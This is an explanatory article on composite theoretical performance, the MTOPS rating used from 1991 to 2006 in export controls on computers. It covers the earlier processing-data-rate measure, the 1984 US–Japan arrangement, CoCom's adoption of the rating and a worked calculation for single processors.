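# Composite Theoretical Performance: The Formula That Rated Computers for Export Control

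## Why export controls needed a single number for computer speed

Composite theoretical performance (CTP) was a rating of computer speed that the United States and its partners used from 1991 to 2006 to decide which computers needed an export licence. Manufacturers calculated it from a machine's hardware specifications, without running a program, and stated the result in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A computer rated above a set value, the control threshold, needed a licence for export to some or all destinations.

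### Licences, dual-use goods and the feared uses

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. In the United States, the Department of Commerce handles licences for dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. Supercomputers are a clear example because a car maker can use one to design vehicles and a weapons laboratory can use the same model to simulate a warhead.

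One country's refusal to export achieves little if a competitor abroad makes the sale, so governments coordinated their controls. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep Western technology from strengthening the Eastern bloc's military. CoCom met regularly in Paris, kept a common list of controlled goods and could stop a member's export, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. After the Cold War its members could not agree on which destinations to control, and CoCom ended in 1994. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, also keep common lists and report transfers and refusals to one another, but none can overrule another's licensing decisions. Both systems needed officials in different countries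 to interpret each entry on the shared list the same way.

Officials had a fairly short list of military uses in mind. The U.S. State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of secret papers from August of that year, mentions nuclear weapons design and testing, anti-submarine warfare and the directed-energy weapons of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study sponsored by the Departments of Commerce and Defense, reports that President George H. W. Bush added codebreaking in a 1992 message to Congress.

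A fast computer was not enough for any of these uses, and some did not strictly require one. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the designers of the first atomic weapons worked with slide rules. Simulating a nuclear explosion also depends on data from real tests, which the few countries that have it guard closely. A state that has the data, though, can use a powerful computer to reduce the number of tests it needs and to help conceal its progress.

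### How a processor does arithmetic

A processor works in steps called clock cycles, and one with an 80-megahertz clock goes through 80 million cycles a second. The number of operations it can complete in a cycle depends on how many arithmetic units it has and how they work, so two processors with the same clock rate can differ widely in speed.

Computers do two main kinds of arithmetic. Fixed-point arithmetic keeps the decimal point in one place, and the numbers are usually whole. Floating-point arithmetic stores a number as a string of digits and an exponent, much as scientific notation does, so one format can hold both very large and very small numbers. Physical simulations rely mainly on floating-point arithmetic. Codebreaking relies more on whole numbers and on logical operations on individual bits.

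Word length is the number of bits in the numbers an operation works on, commonly 16, 32 or 64. A longer word carries more digits, so rounding errors build up more slowly over a long calculation. A 64-bit multiplication also takes more work than a 16-bit one, so a measure that counted them equally would overrate a machine that could handle only short words.

Pipelining raises speed by splitting an operation into stages, as on an assembly line. Suppose a multiplication takes four cycles. A pipelined unit can start a new multiplication every cycle, so after the first result it delivers another every cycle. Ten multiplications take 13 cycles, so the unit averages 77 percent of its full rate. A thousand take 1,003 cycles, and the average rises to 99.7 percent. Pipelined hardware therefore suits programs made of long, regular sequences of the same operation far better than programs whose sequence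 of operations keeps changing.

The arithmetic units also need a supply of numbers. Main memory holds the program and its data. A cache is a smaller, faster memory, closer to the arithmetic units, that keeps copies of data the processor is likely to need again. When the data are not in the cache, the units may have to wait for main memory. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) lists pipelines and caches among the features of nearly every desktop and server computer.

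In a machine with several processors, the processors can share one memory or each have their own. Processors that share a memory may have to wait for access to it. Processors with separate memories exchange data over links called an interconnect. Separate memory does not slow the processors when they work independently, so a hundred processors can run a hundred independent copies of a program in the time one processor takes to run one. When the processors must work together on one problem, latency (the time a message takes) and bandwidth (the amount of data the links carry per second) begin to limit the speed of the whole machine.

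### Peak, sustained, rate and count

Peak performance is the number of operations per second a machine would perform if every arithmetic unit were busy in every cycle. The Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer, ran at 80 million cycles per second and could complete one floating-point addition and one floating-point multiplication in each cycle, so its peak was 160 million floating-point operations per second, or 160 megaflops (Mflops). *Theoretical Peak Performance*, a page on the netlib software site, defines peak performance as the speed that the vendor guarantees the machine will never exceed.

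Sustained performance is the speed a machine achieves on a real program. A program that completed 40 million operations a second on the Cray-1 would run at a quarter of the machine's peak. Half-empty pipelines, slow memory and waiting for other processors all lower the sustained rate. It therefore varies from program to program, while the peak is fixed for a given kind of arithmetic.

Both are rates rather than counts. FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, while FLOP is a number of operations. A machine that ran at 160 Mflops for a whole day would perform about 13.8 trillion FLOP. A machine a tenth as fast would reach the same count in ten days, so a limit on speed delays a calculation but doesn't prevent it.

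A slower computer can delay results until they are no longer useful. Goodman and colleagues give the example of an agency that must break an encryption key within 24 hours because the message is worth little afterwards. Detecting a submarine or a missile requires answers in minutes, seconds or less. Aircraft design has looser deadlines, but engineers who get results overnight can try more variants than engineers who wait a week. Officials who worried about such work therefore had more reason to care about a computer's speed than about how many operations it might perform over its lifetime.

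### The 1984 arrangement with Japan

Until the mid-1980s the United States had little need for a precise measure of computer speed, because nearly every computer bound for a communist country required government approval. The personal computer made that policy unworkable. Manufacturers in many countries were making millions of small computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT. Ten years later, *Building on the Basics* reported as one of its main findings that some computer systems could not be effectively controlled. Once officials had stopped controlling the least powerful computers, they had to define which ones were powerful enough to control.

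Among the fastest computers, the difficulty was Japan, whose manufacturers had begun to compete with American ones in the early 1980s. On 16 March 1984 a senior interagency group in Washington decided to seek an agreement with the Japanese government. According to U.S. State Department papers, the reasoning was that keeping supercomputers out of countries under CoCom embargo would be futile if scientists from those countries could run military programs on one somewhere else. The two governments therefore agreed to attach a "no access" condition to foreign sales, which barred nationals of the embargoed countries from using the machine. Washington treated even the existence of the arrangement as classified.

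According to the same papers, there were only 109 supercomputers of American origin in the world, excluding the Defense Department's, and 65 of them were in the United States. With so few machines, the governments could control them by name. Goodman and colleagues report that for the first seven years the governments coordinated exports of a list of the ten or so fastest models, and added a new model to the controls when it exceeded 100 Mflops. The Commerce Department published no regulations. It agreed informally with the handful of manufacturers on what counted as a supercomputer and which safeguards a given buyer had to accept, such as round-the-clock surveillance, software that logged the machine's activity, or limits on who could use it.

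This method of control suited supercomputers. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) explains that they were large and heavy, came from few suppliers in small quantities, and needed long-term vendor support. A buyer could not easily hide or move one, or keep it running without the vendor.

Manufacturers still disliked it. Because the terms were unpublished, they came to see licensing decisions as arbitrary and suspected that Tokyo held Japanese firms to a lower standard. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, reports their complaint that lax enforcement let Japanese companies sell in markets closed to Americans. The complaint is not proof, since the firms had sales at stake, but the secrecy prevented anyone outside the two governments from checking it.

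Meanwhile, the 100-Mflops level was becoming outdated. The National Academies subpanel cited forecasts that desktop computers would pass it during 1991, which would raise the number of sites to police from a few hundred to tens of thousands. A published formula could replace private judgements about each model with a calculation that anyone could repeat, although any fixed threshold would still go out of date as computers got faster. Congress pushed in that direction in 1988 with a trade act that required the Commerce Department to publish a definition of a supercomputer. In 1991 the United States and Japan stopped naming individual machines and adopted a threshold in MTOPS.

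### What officials wanted from a measure

According to Goodman and colleagues, the designers of CTP wanted a simple measure that applied to a wide range of hardware designs and did not depend on software or the buyer's application. Lawrence (1989) had set a similar standard in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, a government review of the measure then in force. She wrote that an export rating should rank computers by their relative capability, and that its calculation should be consistent and predictable from a machine's architecture. She also thought this was hard to achieve with a single figure because the designs on the market were so varied.

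A manufacturer that can calculate a rating from specifications knows before building a machine whether it will need a licence, and officials in Washington and Tokyo can check the calculation without having the computer in front of them. A measure that covers every design lets one rule apply to both a traditional supercomputer and a cabinet full of microprocessors. Otherwise, a buyer could look for whichever kind of machine the rule rated too low.

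The requirement that seems oddest is that the rating not depend on software, since a computer does nothing without a program. *Benchmarks to Supplant Export "FPDR" Calculations* (Bailey, Brooks and colleagues, 1988) gives the argument for it. The paper came from a committee advising the Commerce Department, made up of six specialists from NASA, four national laboratories and the National Bureau of Standards. An ordinary purchaser asks how a machine will perform on the work at hand, but an export official does not know what the foreign buyer will run, and the buyer may be an adversary. The committee therefore borrowed the minimax rule from game theory, under which a player minimizes the opponent's greatest possible gain. For exports, this means assuming that the buyer has chosen a machine well suited to the task and programmed it well. On that basis, the committee proposed, for most of its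 tests, to measure one processor and multiply by the number of processors, an estimate it called unacceptable for everyday purposes.

This reasoning favours an optimistic rating, and peak performance is the most optimistic one, but it does not establish that the rating should be calculated. Bailey and colleagues wanted export officials to run programs instead. One was a system of 1,000 linear equations, which the manufacturer could solve by any method. Three other sets of tests covered vector arithmetic (one operation applied to a long row of numbers), operations on single numbers and logical operations on bits. They wanted a separate limit for each of the four. Merging the scores would require weights, and the right weights depend on the buyer's programs, which the official does not know. Two of the six were uneasy even about multiplying a score by the number of processors. They preferred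 to run a copy of the test on all the processors at once, which would reveal any competition for memory.

Gordon Bell, then chief scientist at the computer maker Stardent, reached a similar view in a 1991 opinion column, *If you like pointless exercises*. He doubted that any new single number could cover all the situations officials might want to control. He advised the Commerce Department to choose one or two familiar test programs according to the use it feared, whether weapons calculations, real-time control or decryption.

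Testing a computer meant obtaining a working machine and tuning the programs for it, and Bailey and colleagues expected to need qualified independent laboratories. A formula avoided all this, but using one committed the governments to assumptions that Goodman and colleagues later spelled out. Controls on fast computers make sense only if some problems of great importance to national security need such machines. Setting the controls at a level of CTP also assumes that computing speed is the property that matters most for those problems, and that a single metric, applied to one computer at a time, measures it well enough.

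The researchers' own attempt to find a suitable threshold depended on the second assumption, that machines with equal ratings are equally useful. To learn how much computing a military application needed, they asked the people who worked on it for the smallest configuration that would do the job, then looked up that machine's CTP. That rating is a minimum for all computers only if the assumption holds, and the study identified applications for which it did not. In command and control systems, for example, a key requirement was communication between computers, which the CTP of an individual machine did not reflect.

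## The earlier measure and the adoption of CTP

Before CTP, officials rated computers for export control by processing data rate (PDR), a calculated figure expressed in bits per second. Its definitions had built up over 15 to 20 years by 1989, when Lawrence reviewed them for the Commerce Department at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards. Export decisions also depended on other criteria, such as the size of the computer's main memory.

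### How officials calculated PDR

PDR was an estimate of how many bits a processor handled each second. Arithmetic requires an instruction (a coded command such as "add") and an operand (a number to work on), both of which take up bits. An official added up the bits in an assumed mix of instructions and operands, then divided the total by the time the processor took to carry out the mix.

Hong Kong's *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* (1988) contain the whole formula, with definitions that largely match the American ones Lawrence quotes. For fixed-point arithmetic it was:

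(0.85 × bits in an addition instruction + 0.15 × bits in a multiplication instruction + 0.55 × bits in an operand) ÷ (0.85 × time for an addition + 0.15 × time for a multiplication)

The weights describe an imaginary program with 85 additions for every 15 multiplications. The floating-point formula had the same form but used a mix of 85 percent fixed-point additions, 9 percent floating-point additions and 6 percent floating-point multiplications. The operand weight of 0.55 was split into 0.40 for fixed-point numbers and 0.15 for floating-point ones. The processor's PDR was the larger of the two results.

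Consider­ed as an example, a hypothetical machine has 32-bit instructions, 16-bit fixed-point numbers and 32-bit floating-point numbers. Fixed-point addition takes 0.5 microseconds, floating-point addition takes 1, and multiplication of either kind takes 2. The fixed-point formula gives 40.8 bits in 0.725 microseconds, or about 56 million bits per second (Mbit/s). The floating-point formula gives 43.2 bits in 0.635 microseconds, or about 68 Mbit/s, so the machine's PDR is 68.

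Nearly three-quarters of those 43.2 bits come from the instructions rather than the numbers. Lengthening the instructions to 48 bits and changing nothing else would raise the PDR to 93, although the machine would do the same arithmetic at the same speed. Doubling the speed of all floating-point arithmetic, which matters far more to a physicist, would raise it only to about 82.

The times in the formula came from the manufacturer. Under Hong Kong's *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations*, officials used the certified or openly published time of the fastest suitable instruction. If the manufacturer published only a longest and a shortest time, they added the longest to twice the shortest and divided by three. The regulations also made an allowance for small caches. They assumed that a 4-kilobyte cache would hold what the processor needed 75 percent of the time, and that a 64-kilobyte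 cache always would. If an addition took 0.5 microseconds from the cache and 1.5 from main memory, the official time with the smaller cache would be 0.75 microseconds. According to Lawrence, the American regulations of October 1987 made no such allowance.

For a computer with several processors, the calculation depended on whether they shared a memory. If they did, the official took the full PDR of the fastest processor and added 75 percent of the PDR of each of the others. Four of the hypothetical processors sharing a memory would rate 68 + 3 × 51, or 221 Mbit/s. If the processors had separate memories, the official treated each one as a separate computer, so the same four would count as four computers rated at 68 Mbit/s each.

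### Why experts disagreed about the same machine

By the late 1980s, people who applied these definitions to the same computer were getting different answers. The Defense Department tried to resolve the disagreements with a draft handbook of six worked examples, and Lawrence's report was partly a review of that draft. She found that the examples left many disputes unresolved and were sometimes inconsistent with one another.

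One dispute concerned registers, the small stores inside a processor that hold the numbers it is using. The rules timed an instruction with its operand in the "most immediate storage", the part of main memory quickest to reach, but did not make clear whether this included registers. If it did not, a machine that relied on many registers in place of a cache could get a rating well below its real ability. If it did, the rating would combine the speed of a quick addition between two registers with the length in bits of a different, longer instruction that could reach any address in main memory. The handbook left registers out in one example and counted the ones that held instructions in another.

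Pipelines caused a similar problem. One example in the handbook spread a pipeline's start-up time over a limited number of additions, one for each set of registers. Lawrence pointed out that the processor could apparently reuse the first set as soon as it was free and continue without a pause. Her reading cut the calculated time of an addition by 25 percent. If every other time in the formula fell by as much, the PDR would rise by a third with no change to the hardware.

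A coprocessor is a second chip that takes over some of the main processor's work, often the floating-point arithmetic. The handbook rated a processor and its coprocessor as one unit because both followed a single stream of instructions. In some pairs the two chips could work at the same time, while in others they had to take turns, and Lawrence wanted guidance on how to distinguish the two kinds of pair in the calculation.

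The definitions suited array processors even less. In these machines, one control unit broadcasts each instruction to many simple processing elements, which execute it simultaneously on numbers in their own memories. The rules required officials to time an instruction with both it and its operand in the same fast storage, but in an array processor the two were in different places. It was also unclear whether each element counted as a processor, because the control unit did part of a processor's job.

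The length of number to use in the calculation was also open to argument. The rules called for the shortest operand a machine offered, with a minimum of 16 bits for fixed-point numbers and 30 for floating-point. One machine in the handbook accepted 16-bit numbers but converted them internally to 32 bits, and the handbook's calculation used 32. Lawrence thought 16 equally reasonable. On the invented machine above, the choice would change the PDR from 68 to 78. She also noted that the preference for short numbers suited science poorly, since scientific work often needs long ones, and that PDR gave no credit for operations other than arithmetic. A machine built for the logical operations used in codebreaking could therefore rate far below its value for that work.

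Better drafting could settle some of these disputes, such as whether a register counts as memory, but it could not make a formula designed around one processor and one memory suit an array of a thousand processing elements. Lawrence asked for new definitions for modern designs and a written account of the reasons behind the rules, which officials could use when a machine fell between two categories. Bailey and colleagues had reported in 1988 that modern designs were making the floating-point version of PDR increasingly difficult to apply, which was why the Commerce Department had asked them to look at replacing it.

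### Sixteen processors pass and two fail

Lawrence's most damaging example came from the rule for separate memories. Under the American rules for exports to China, a computer could get a licence if it met either of two pairs of limits: a PDR of 155 Mbit/s and 72 megabits of main memory, or a PDR of 100 Mbit/s and 134.5 megabits. Lawrence noted that the government had since revised these limits, but the definitions behind them were still in force.

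She compared two computers built from the same processor, which rated 88 Mbit/s. One was a hypercube, a design in which each processor has its own memory and direct links to several neighbours. It had sixteen processors with 8 megabits of memory each. Because the memories were separate, the official rated each processor alone, which kept the rating below the limit of 100 Mbit/s. The memories totalled 128 megabits, below the limit of 134.5. The hypercube therefore met the second pair of limits, so they did not rule out a licence.

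The other computer had only two of these processors, connected to a shared memory of 80 megabits. The official had to combine their rates as 88 + 0.75 × 88, which gives 154 Mbit/s. That was too fast for the second pair of limits. It was just slow enough for the first pair, but the memory was 8 megabits too large. Because the computer met neither pair of limits, the government would have refused the licence.

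The hypercube had eight times as many processors and 1.6 times as much memory as the smaller machine. Lawrence judged it substantially more capable of useful work, and a buyer with any program that could be divided would have preferred it. Some programs would still have run better on the smaller machine, such as one that could not be divided and needed more than 8 megabits in one place.

The regulations defined a cumulative rate, which added up the rates of every processor in a sale, but officials did not always apply it. With it, the hypercube would have rated 1,408 Mbit/s (16 × 88) instead of 88. If its sixteen processors had shared one memory, the 75 percent rule would have given 1,078 Mbit/s.

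This range helps to explain why two groups of government advisers complained of opposite errors within a year. Bailey and colleagues observed that past evaluations had deducted a quarter for shared memory and nothing for separate memories. They noted that one could call this unfair to machines with separate memories, which are often harder to program well. Lawrence showed a machine with separate memories escaping control altogether. Both complaints could be correct, because an official had added the processors together in the first case but not in the second.

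### CoCom changes measures

While NIST was examining PDR, the Commerce Department was trying another unit. Goodman and colleagues trace this effort to December 1988, when the department published its first proposed definition of a supercomputer, with a standard formula for calculating performance. The proposal set the threshold at 160 Mflops, the peak performance of the Cray-1, which industry thought too low. In January 1990 the department proposed three thresholds, at 100, 150 and 300 Mflops, with stricter safeguards above each one, but neither proposal became final.

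CoCom's members adopted CTP in June 1990 as part of a wider reform of their controls. According to Goodman and colleagues, an Mtops was roughly equivalent to an Mflops, but CTP also covered work other than floating-point arithmetic, allowed for differences in word length and could rate small computers as well as large ones. A floating-point measure would have been enough for supercomputers, but CoCom's list also covered ordinary computers.

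Governments were still relaxing controls in terms of PDR in 1990, the year they agreed to replace it. In a statement that year, the White House press secretary, Fitzwater, described an American proposal to free computers with a PDR of up to 275 Mbit/s from control. Tech Monitor, a trade news service, reported that companies could now apply for licences on computers of up to 1,000 Mbit/s, which included IBM 3090E mainframes and personal computers built on Intel's 80486 chip.

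On 23 May 1991 the seventeen CoCom governments agreed in Paris on a shorter list of controlled goods, the Core List. It cut the existing controls by half, on top of a one-third cut in June 1990. The governments planned to put it fully into effect on 1 September. According to the *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Multilateral Export Controls* (1991), the list ended controls on most of the computers the United States was exporting.

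The supercomputer agreement with Japan followed two weeks later. Negotiators had been revising the 1984 arrangement since March, under pressure from manufacturers and the prospect of European competitors not bound by it, and finished on 6 June. The next day the White House published *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (1991), which defined a supercomputer as a computer rated above 195 Mtops. Each government could take 30 days to review the other's licence applications. Goodman and colleagues report that exporters seemed pleased at first, because some of the levels were higher than the Commerce Department had first proposed and at least one machine, the Cray XMS, was freed from controls.

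The Commerce Department published the CTP formula and the supercomputer definition in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 6 February 1992 (57 FR 4553). By 1993, the year some reference pages give for CTP's introduction, CoCom had used it for three years and the agreement with Japan for two.

In 1993 the Clinton administration moved to raise the thresholds. Workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, were beginning to count as supercomputers. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics early that year, an employee asked him to raise the limits because the company's new models exceeded them. In September his administration decided to free computers of up to 194 MTOPS, up from 12.5, and to seek a supercomputer threshold of 2,000, according to the news report *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*. Japan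 agreed only to 1,500. That threshold took effect on 24 February 1994 with the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a Commerce Department rule that also revised the instructions for calculating CTP.

### Bell's objections

Bell's column attacking the new measure appeared in May 1991, before the agreement with Japan was complete. As Stardent's chief scientist he had a commercial interest in lighter controls, but he also knew how engineers measured computers. Bell considered PDR acceptable if officials insisted on a single number, because it came close to the peak speed that manufacturers advertised and could be verified by experiment. CTP had "no physical significance", he wrote, because it mixed rates for logical, whole-number and floating-point operations with word lengths and what he called random constants. He argued that no machine could deliver the speed that the rating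 implied, and that real computers would be rated too high or too low at random.

He also objected that the measure would bring more companies under control, because a machine that did fast logical operations on 16-bit data could get the same rating as one that did 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. The range that worried officials, 200 to 1,500 MTOPS, was already close to the performance of powerful workstations.

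Bell was right that one could test part of a PDR. An engineer could time a long loop of additions and multiplications in the prescribed mix and compare the result with the manufacturer's figures. But the rules relied on published times, and Bell wanted them to also require that a machine achieve its PDR on a test program.

Such a test would have settled few of the disputes that Lawrence described, because timing a machine does not determine how many instruction bits to count, whether a register is part of main memory or whether sixteen linked processors are one computer. PDR's 75 percent for each further processor was as much a fixed constant as anything in CTP. Bell also said that PDR signified a machine's ability to do 64-bit arithmetic, but the definitions called for the shortest numbers available. PDR's ratings could also err at random, as the hypercube had already shown in a licence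 decision, where such errors mattered most.

CTP corrected some of these faults. An official rated each computing element, adjusted the result for word length and combined the elements into one figure for the machine, even when they had separate memories, so a sixteen-processor hypercube could no longer be rated as sixteen small computers. The formula also counted logical operations. Bell saw this as a way to draw in more companies, but an official worried about codebreaking had good reason to want it.

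His complaint about arbitrary constants holds up better. When the Bureau of Export Administration revised the instructions for calculating CTP in 1994, it warned exporters that the changes might affect whether some computers needed a licence, and even whether they counted as supercomputers, although the computers themselves had not changed.

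## How the formula rated a single processor

The Commerce Department's revised instructions of 1994 set out the calculation in three steps. An exporter worked out how fast each computing element ran, adjusted that speed for word length to get the element's theoretical performance (TP), and then combined the TPs into the CTP. If a processor had only one element, its TP was also its CTP, but a single chip could contain several elements, so rating one processor often took all three steps.

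A computing element was typically an arithmetic logical unit, the circuit that carries out operations such as addition. The exporter ignored any element, such as a disk or display controller, that only handled input, output or peripheral equipment.

The online text of the 1994 notice has image codes in place of several formulas. *Category 4*, the chapter on computers in the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001), includes those formulas in full and uses the same method for a single processor. An annex to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1334/2000* (2000) gave European exporters the same formula.

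### The effective rate

The first step was to calculate each element's effective calculating rate, R, which depended on the time an operation took in microseconds. Dividing 1 by that time gives a rate in millions of operations per second, so an operation that takes 0.01 microseconds has a rate of 100. The kind of element determined which operation the exporter timed and how much that operation counted.

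| What the element could do | Effective rate R |
|---|---|
| Fixed-point addition | 1 ÷ (3 × addition time) |
| Fixed-point multiplication but not addition | 1 ÷ multiplication time |
| Other fixed-point arithmetic only | 1 ÷ (3 × time of the fastest operation) |
| Floating-point addition or multiplication | The larger of 1 ÷ addition time and 1 ÷ multiplication time |
| Floating-point division, but not addition or multiplication | 1 ÷ division time |
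| Floating-point reciprocals, but none of the above | 1 ÷ reciprocal time |
| Simple logical operations only | 1 ÷ (3 × time of an exclusive OR) |
| Special logical operations only | Results per second × word length ÷ 64 |

If one element could do both fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic, the exporter calculated both rates, adjusted them for word length and kept the larger.

For floating-point arithmetic, the formula counted only the faster of addition and multiplication. A unit that added in 0.01 microseconds and multiplied in 0.04 had an R of 100. A unit that did either operation in 0.01 microseconds had the same R, although it might run a program full of multiplications four times as fast.

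The 3 in the fixed-point formula meant that adding two whole numbers counted a third as much as a floating-point addition that took the same time. The Commerce Department gave no reason for the figure in its instructions. Some discount is reasonable because a floating-point unit also has to line up the exponents before adding the digits and adjust the exponent of the result afterward.

The discount did not apply to an element that could multiply whole numbers but not add them, so giving such an element the ability to add could lower its rating. Suppose a multiply-only unit runs at 100 MHz and completes one multiplication per cycle, so its R is 100. If its designers let it add as well, also in one cycle but never at the same time as it multiplies, the exporter has to use the addition time, and R falls to 33.3. The two formulas agree only when a multiplication takes three times as long as an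 addition, which may be the ratio that CTP's designers had in mind.

Logic processors, which did no arithmetic, had their own rules. For a simple logic processor, the exporter timed the exclusive OR (XOR), an operation common in encryption that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. An XOR counted as much as a fixed-point addition with the same word length and execution time. If the hardware had no XOR, the exporter timed its fastest simple logical operation.

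Special logic processors used none of the standard arithmetic or logical operations. For these processors, the exporter counted results, regardless of how much work each one took. Suppose a codebreaking chip tests 10 million keys a second, working on 64 bits at a time, and produces one result per key. It would rate 10 MTOPS, although a general-purpose processor might need hundreds of operations to test a single key. Unlike PDR, CTP counted logical operations, but it could still greatly underrate a codebreaking chip.

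### Pipelines and simultaneous operations

A pipelined unit was rated at the speed it reached with a full pipeline, if that was faster than its speed without pipelining. At 100 MHz, a unit that takes four cycles to multiply can do 25 million multiplications per second without pipelining and 100 million with a full pipeline, so the exporter used 100 million.

This rule settled the argument over start-up time that Lawrence had found in the PDR handbook. CTP left out start-up time, so it overstated how fast a processor would run short calculations.

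If a unit could do the same operation several times in one cycle, the exporter divided the cycle time by the number of identical operations. At 100 MHz a cycle lasts 0.01 microseconds, so a unit that completed two floating-point additions per cycle had an execution time of 0.005 microseconds and an R of 200.

When a processor did different operations in the same cycle, the exporter had to treat each operation as a separate computing element. A unit that performed an addition and a multiplication in one cycle counted as two elements, one that added and one that multiplied. This was necessary because the formula for R takes only the larger of the two floating-point rates, so as a single element the unit would have received no credit for its second operation.

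The two treatments gave different totals for the same peak speed, because every element after the first counted at 75 percent when the elements shared a memory. A 100 MHz processor that did two 64-bit additions per cycle would rate 200 MTOPS. If it did one addition and one multiplication instead, it would rate 100 + 0.75 × 100, or 175. Both versions have a peak of 200 Mflops, but the one with the lower rating would usually be better at solving a system of linear equations, because that work consists largely of multiplications followed by additions.

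### The adjustment for word length

In the second step the exporter multiplied R by a word-length adjustment, L, to obtain the element's TP:

TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + word length ÷ 96

The constants give a 64-bit operation full credit. The last column below shows the total credit when a unit does as many short operations as fit into 64 bits, such as two 32-bit additions instead of one 64-bit addition.

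| Word length in bits | L | Credit for 64 bits' worth of operations |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 8 | 5/12 | 3.33 |

An operation kept at least one-third of its credit, however short the word. L can also be written as (word length + 32) ÷ 96, so each operation counted as though it handled 32 more bits than it did. PDR similarly credited a processor for the bits in its instructions as well as those in its numbers.

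As the table shows, this allowance favoured hardware that could split a long word into several short ones. A unit that did eight 8-bit additions in the time of one 64-bit addition would get more than three times the credit, although this doesn't help a physicist who needs 64-bit precision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that replaced CTP, says that the allowance overstated scientific capability by up to a factor of two for systems built from common microprocessors. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the current US controls on AI chips, multiplies the operation rate by the word length itself, so it has no such allowance.

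The exporter calculated a TP for every word length the element supported and kept the highest. Suppose an element at 100 MHz needs two cycles for a 64-bit floating-point addition but only one for a 32-bit addition. Its TP is 50 at 64 bits and 66.7 at 32 bits, so its rating is 66.7. Under PDR, officials had to use the shortest permitted numbers, even if longer ones gave a higher result.

If an operation combined numbers of different lengths, the exporter used the longest as the word length. A floating-point unit often has separate circuits for the digits and the exponent, and the exporter rated these together as one element, using the word length of the complete number. Special logic processors received no further adjustment for word length because their formula for R already included it.

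Bell complained in 1991, before the revision, that a machine doing fast 16-bit logic could get the same rating as one doing 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Under the 1994 instructions, these constants made a 16-bit XOR count for one-third times one-half, or one-sixth, of a 64-bit floating-point operation. A simple logic processor could therefore match 100 million floating-point additions a second, as Bell said, but only by performing 600 million XORs a second.

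The hypothetical machine with a PDR of 68 Mbit/s shows how much CTP differs from PDR. It adds 16-bit whole numbers in 0.5 microseconds and 32-bit floating-point numbers in 1 microsecond, and multiplies more slowly. If a single element does all this arithmetic, its fixed-point TP is 0.33 and its floating-point TP is 0.67, so the machine rates 0.67 MTOPS. Lengthening its instructions raised its PDR but does not change its CTP. Doubling the speed of its floating-point arithmetic doubles its CTP but raised its PDR by only a fifth. In both cases, CTP reflects the machine's usefulness to a scientist more closely than PDR does.

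PDR was more sensitive than CTP to slow multiplication. If a floating-point multiplication on the same machine took 20 microseconds instead of 2, the PDR would fall from 68 to 56. The CTP would stay at 0.67 because addition is already the faster operation, so the multiplication time does not affect the result.

### A 100 MHz processor

For example, a 100 MHz processor might complete three operations in every cycle: a 64-bit floating-point addition, a 64-bit floating-point multiplication and a 64-bit fixed-point addition. Because the operations are different, it has three computing elements. A cycle lasts 0.01 microseconds, so each floating-point element has an R of 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100. The fixed-point adder has an R of 1 ÷ (3 × 0.01), or 33.3. L is 1 at 64 bits, so each element's TP equals its R.

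The exporter then listed the elements from highest to lowest TP and added the full TP of the first to 75 percent of the TP of each of the others, because the elements share a memory. The right-hand columns below repeat the calculation for an otherwise identical processor that handles only 32-bit numbers.

| Element | R | TP at 64 bits | Added to CTP | TP at 32 bits | Added to CTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
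| Floating-point adder | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Floating-point multiplier | 100 | 100 | 75 | 66.7 | 50 |
| Fixed-point adder | 33.3 | 33.3 | 25 | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| Whole processor | | | 200 | | 133.3 |

The 64-bit processor rates 200 Mtops and has a peak of 200 Mflops. The figures match because the fixed-point adder contributes 25 points, the same amount that the multiplier loses to the 75 percent rule. Goodman and colleagues likewise describe an Mtops as roughly equivalent to an Mflops, but the match depends on the mix of units. Without a fixed-point adder, the processor would rate 175, though its floating-point peak would be the same. With a fixed-point multiplier that also worked in every cycle, it would rate 275, because on a literal reading of the instructions that multiplier is a separate element with no addition and gets an R of 100.

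At 32 bits the peak is still 200 Mflops, but the CTP falls by a third to 133.3. If the 64-bit processor could also split each of its units to do two 32-bit operations per cycle, every R would double for 32-bit operations and the CTP would rise to 266.7, although 64-bit arithmetic would be no faster.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a handbook for the measure that replaced CTP, says one could think of a CTP rating as a "not to exceed" value. This is only loosely accurate, because the processor without a fixed-point adder can perform 200 million floating-point operations a second, more than its rating of 175.

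The Bureau of Industry and Security said a rating of 6 MTOPS was similar to the performance of Intel's 386, a 1980s desktop processor. The 100 MHz example would rate about 33 times as high.

### The evidence behind a rating

For each word length, the exporter used the fastest instruction and the shortest execution time that the manufacturer had certified. Unlike PDR, the new calculation did not average long and short published times.

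Some hardware finishes a multiplication early if one of the numbers is 0 or 1. These unusually short times were the only ones the exporter had to disregard. If they had counted, a manufacturer's fastest certified multiplication might have been one that required almost no calculation.

The instructions also settled the old dispute over registers. The exporter used the times for pipelined or register-to-register operations if the processor had either kind. If it had neither, the exporter used the time for an operation between a register and memory or, failing that, for one entirely in memory. Memory speed therefore did not affect R for a processor with register-to-register instructions.

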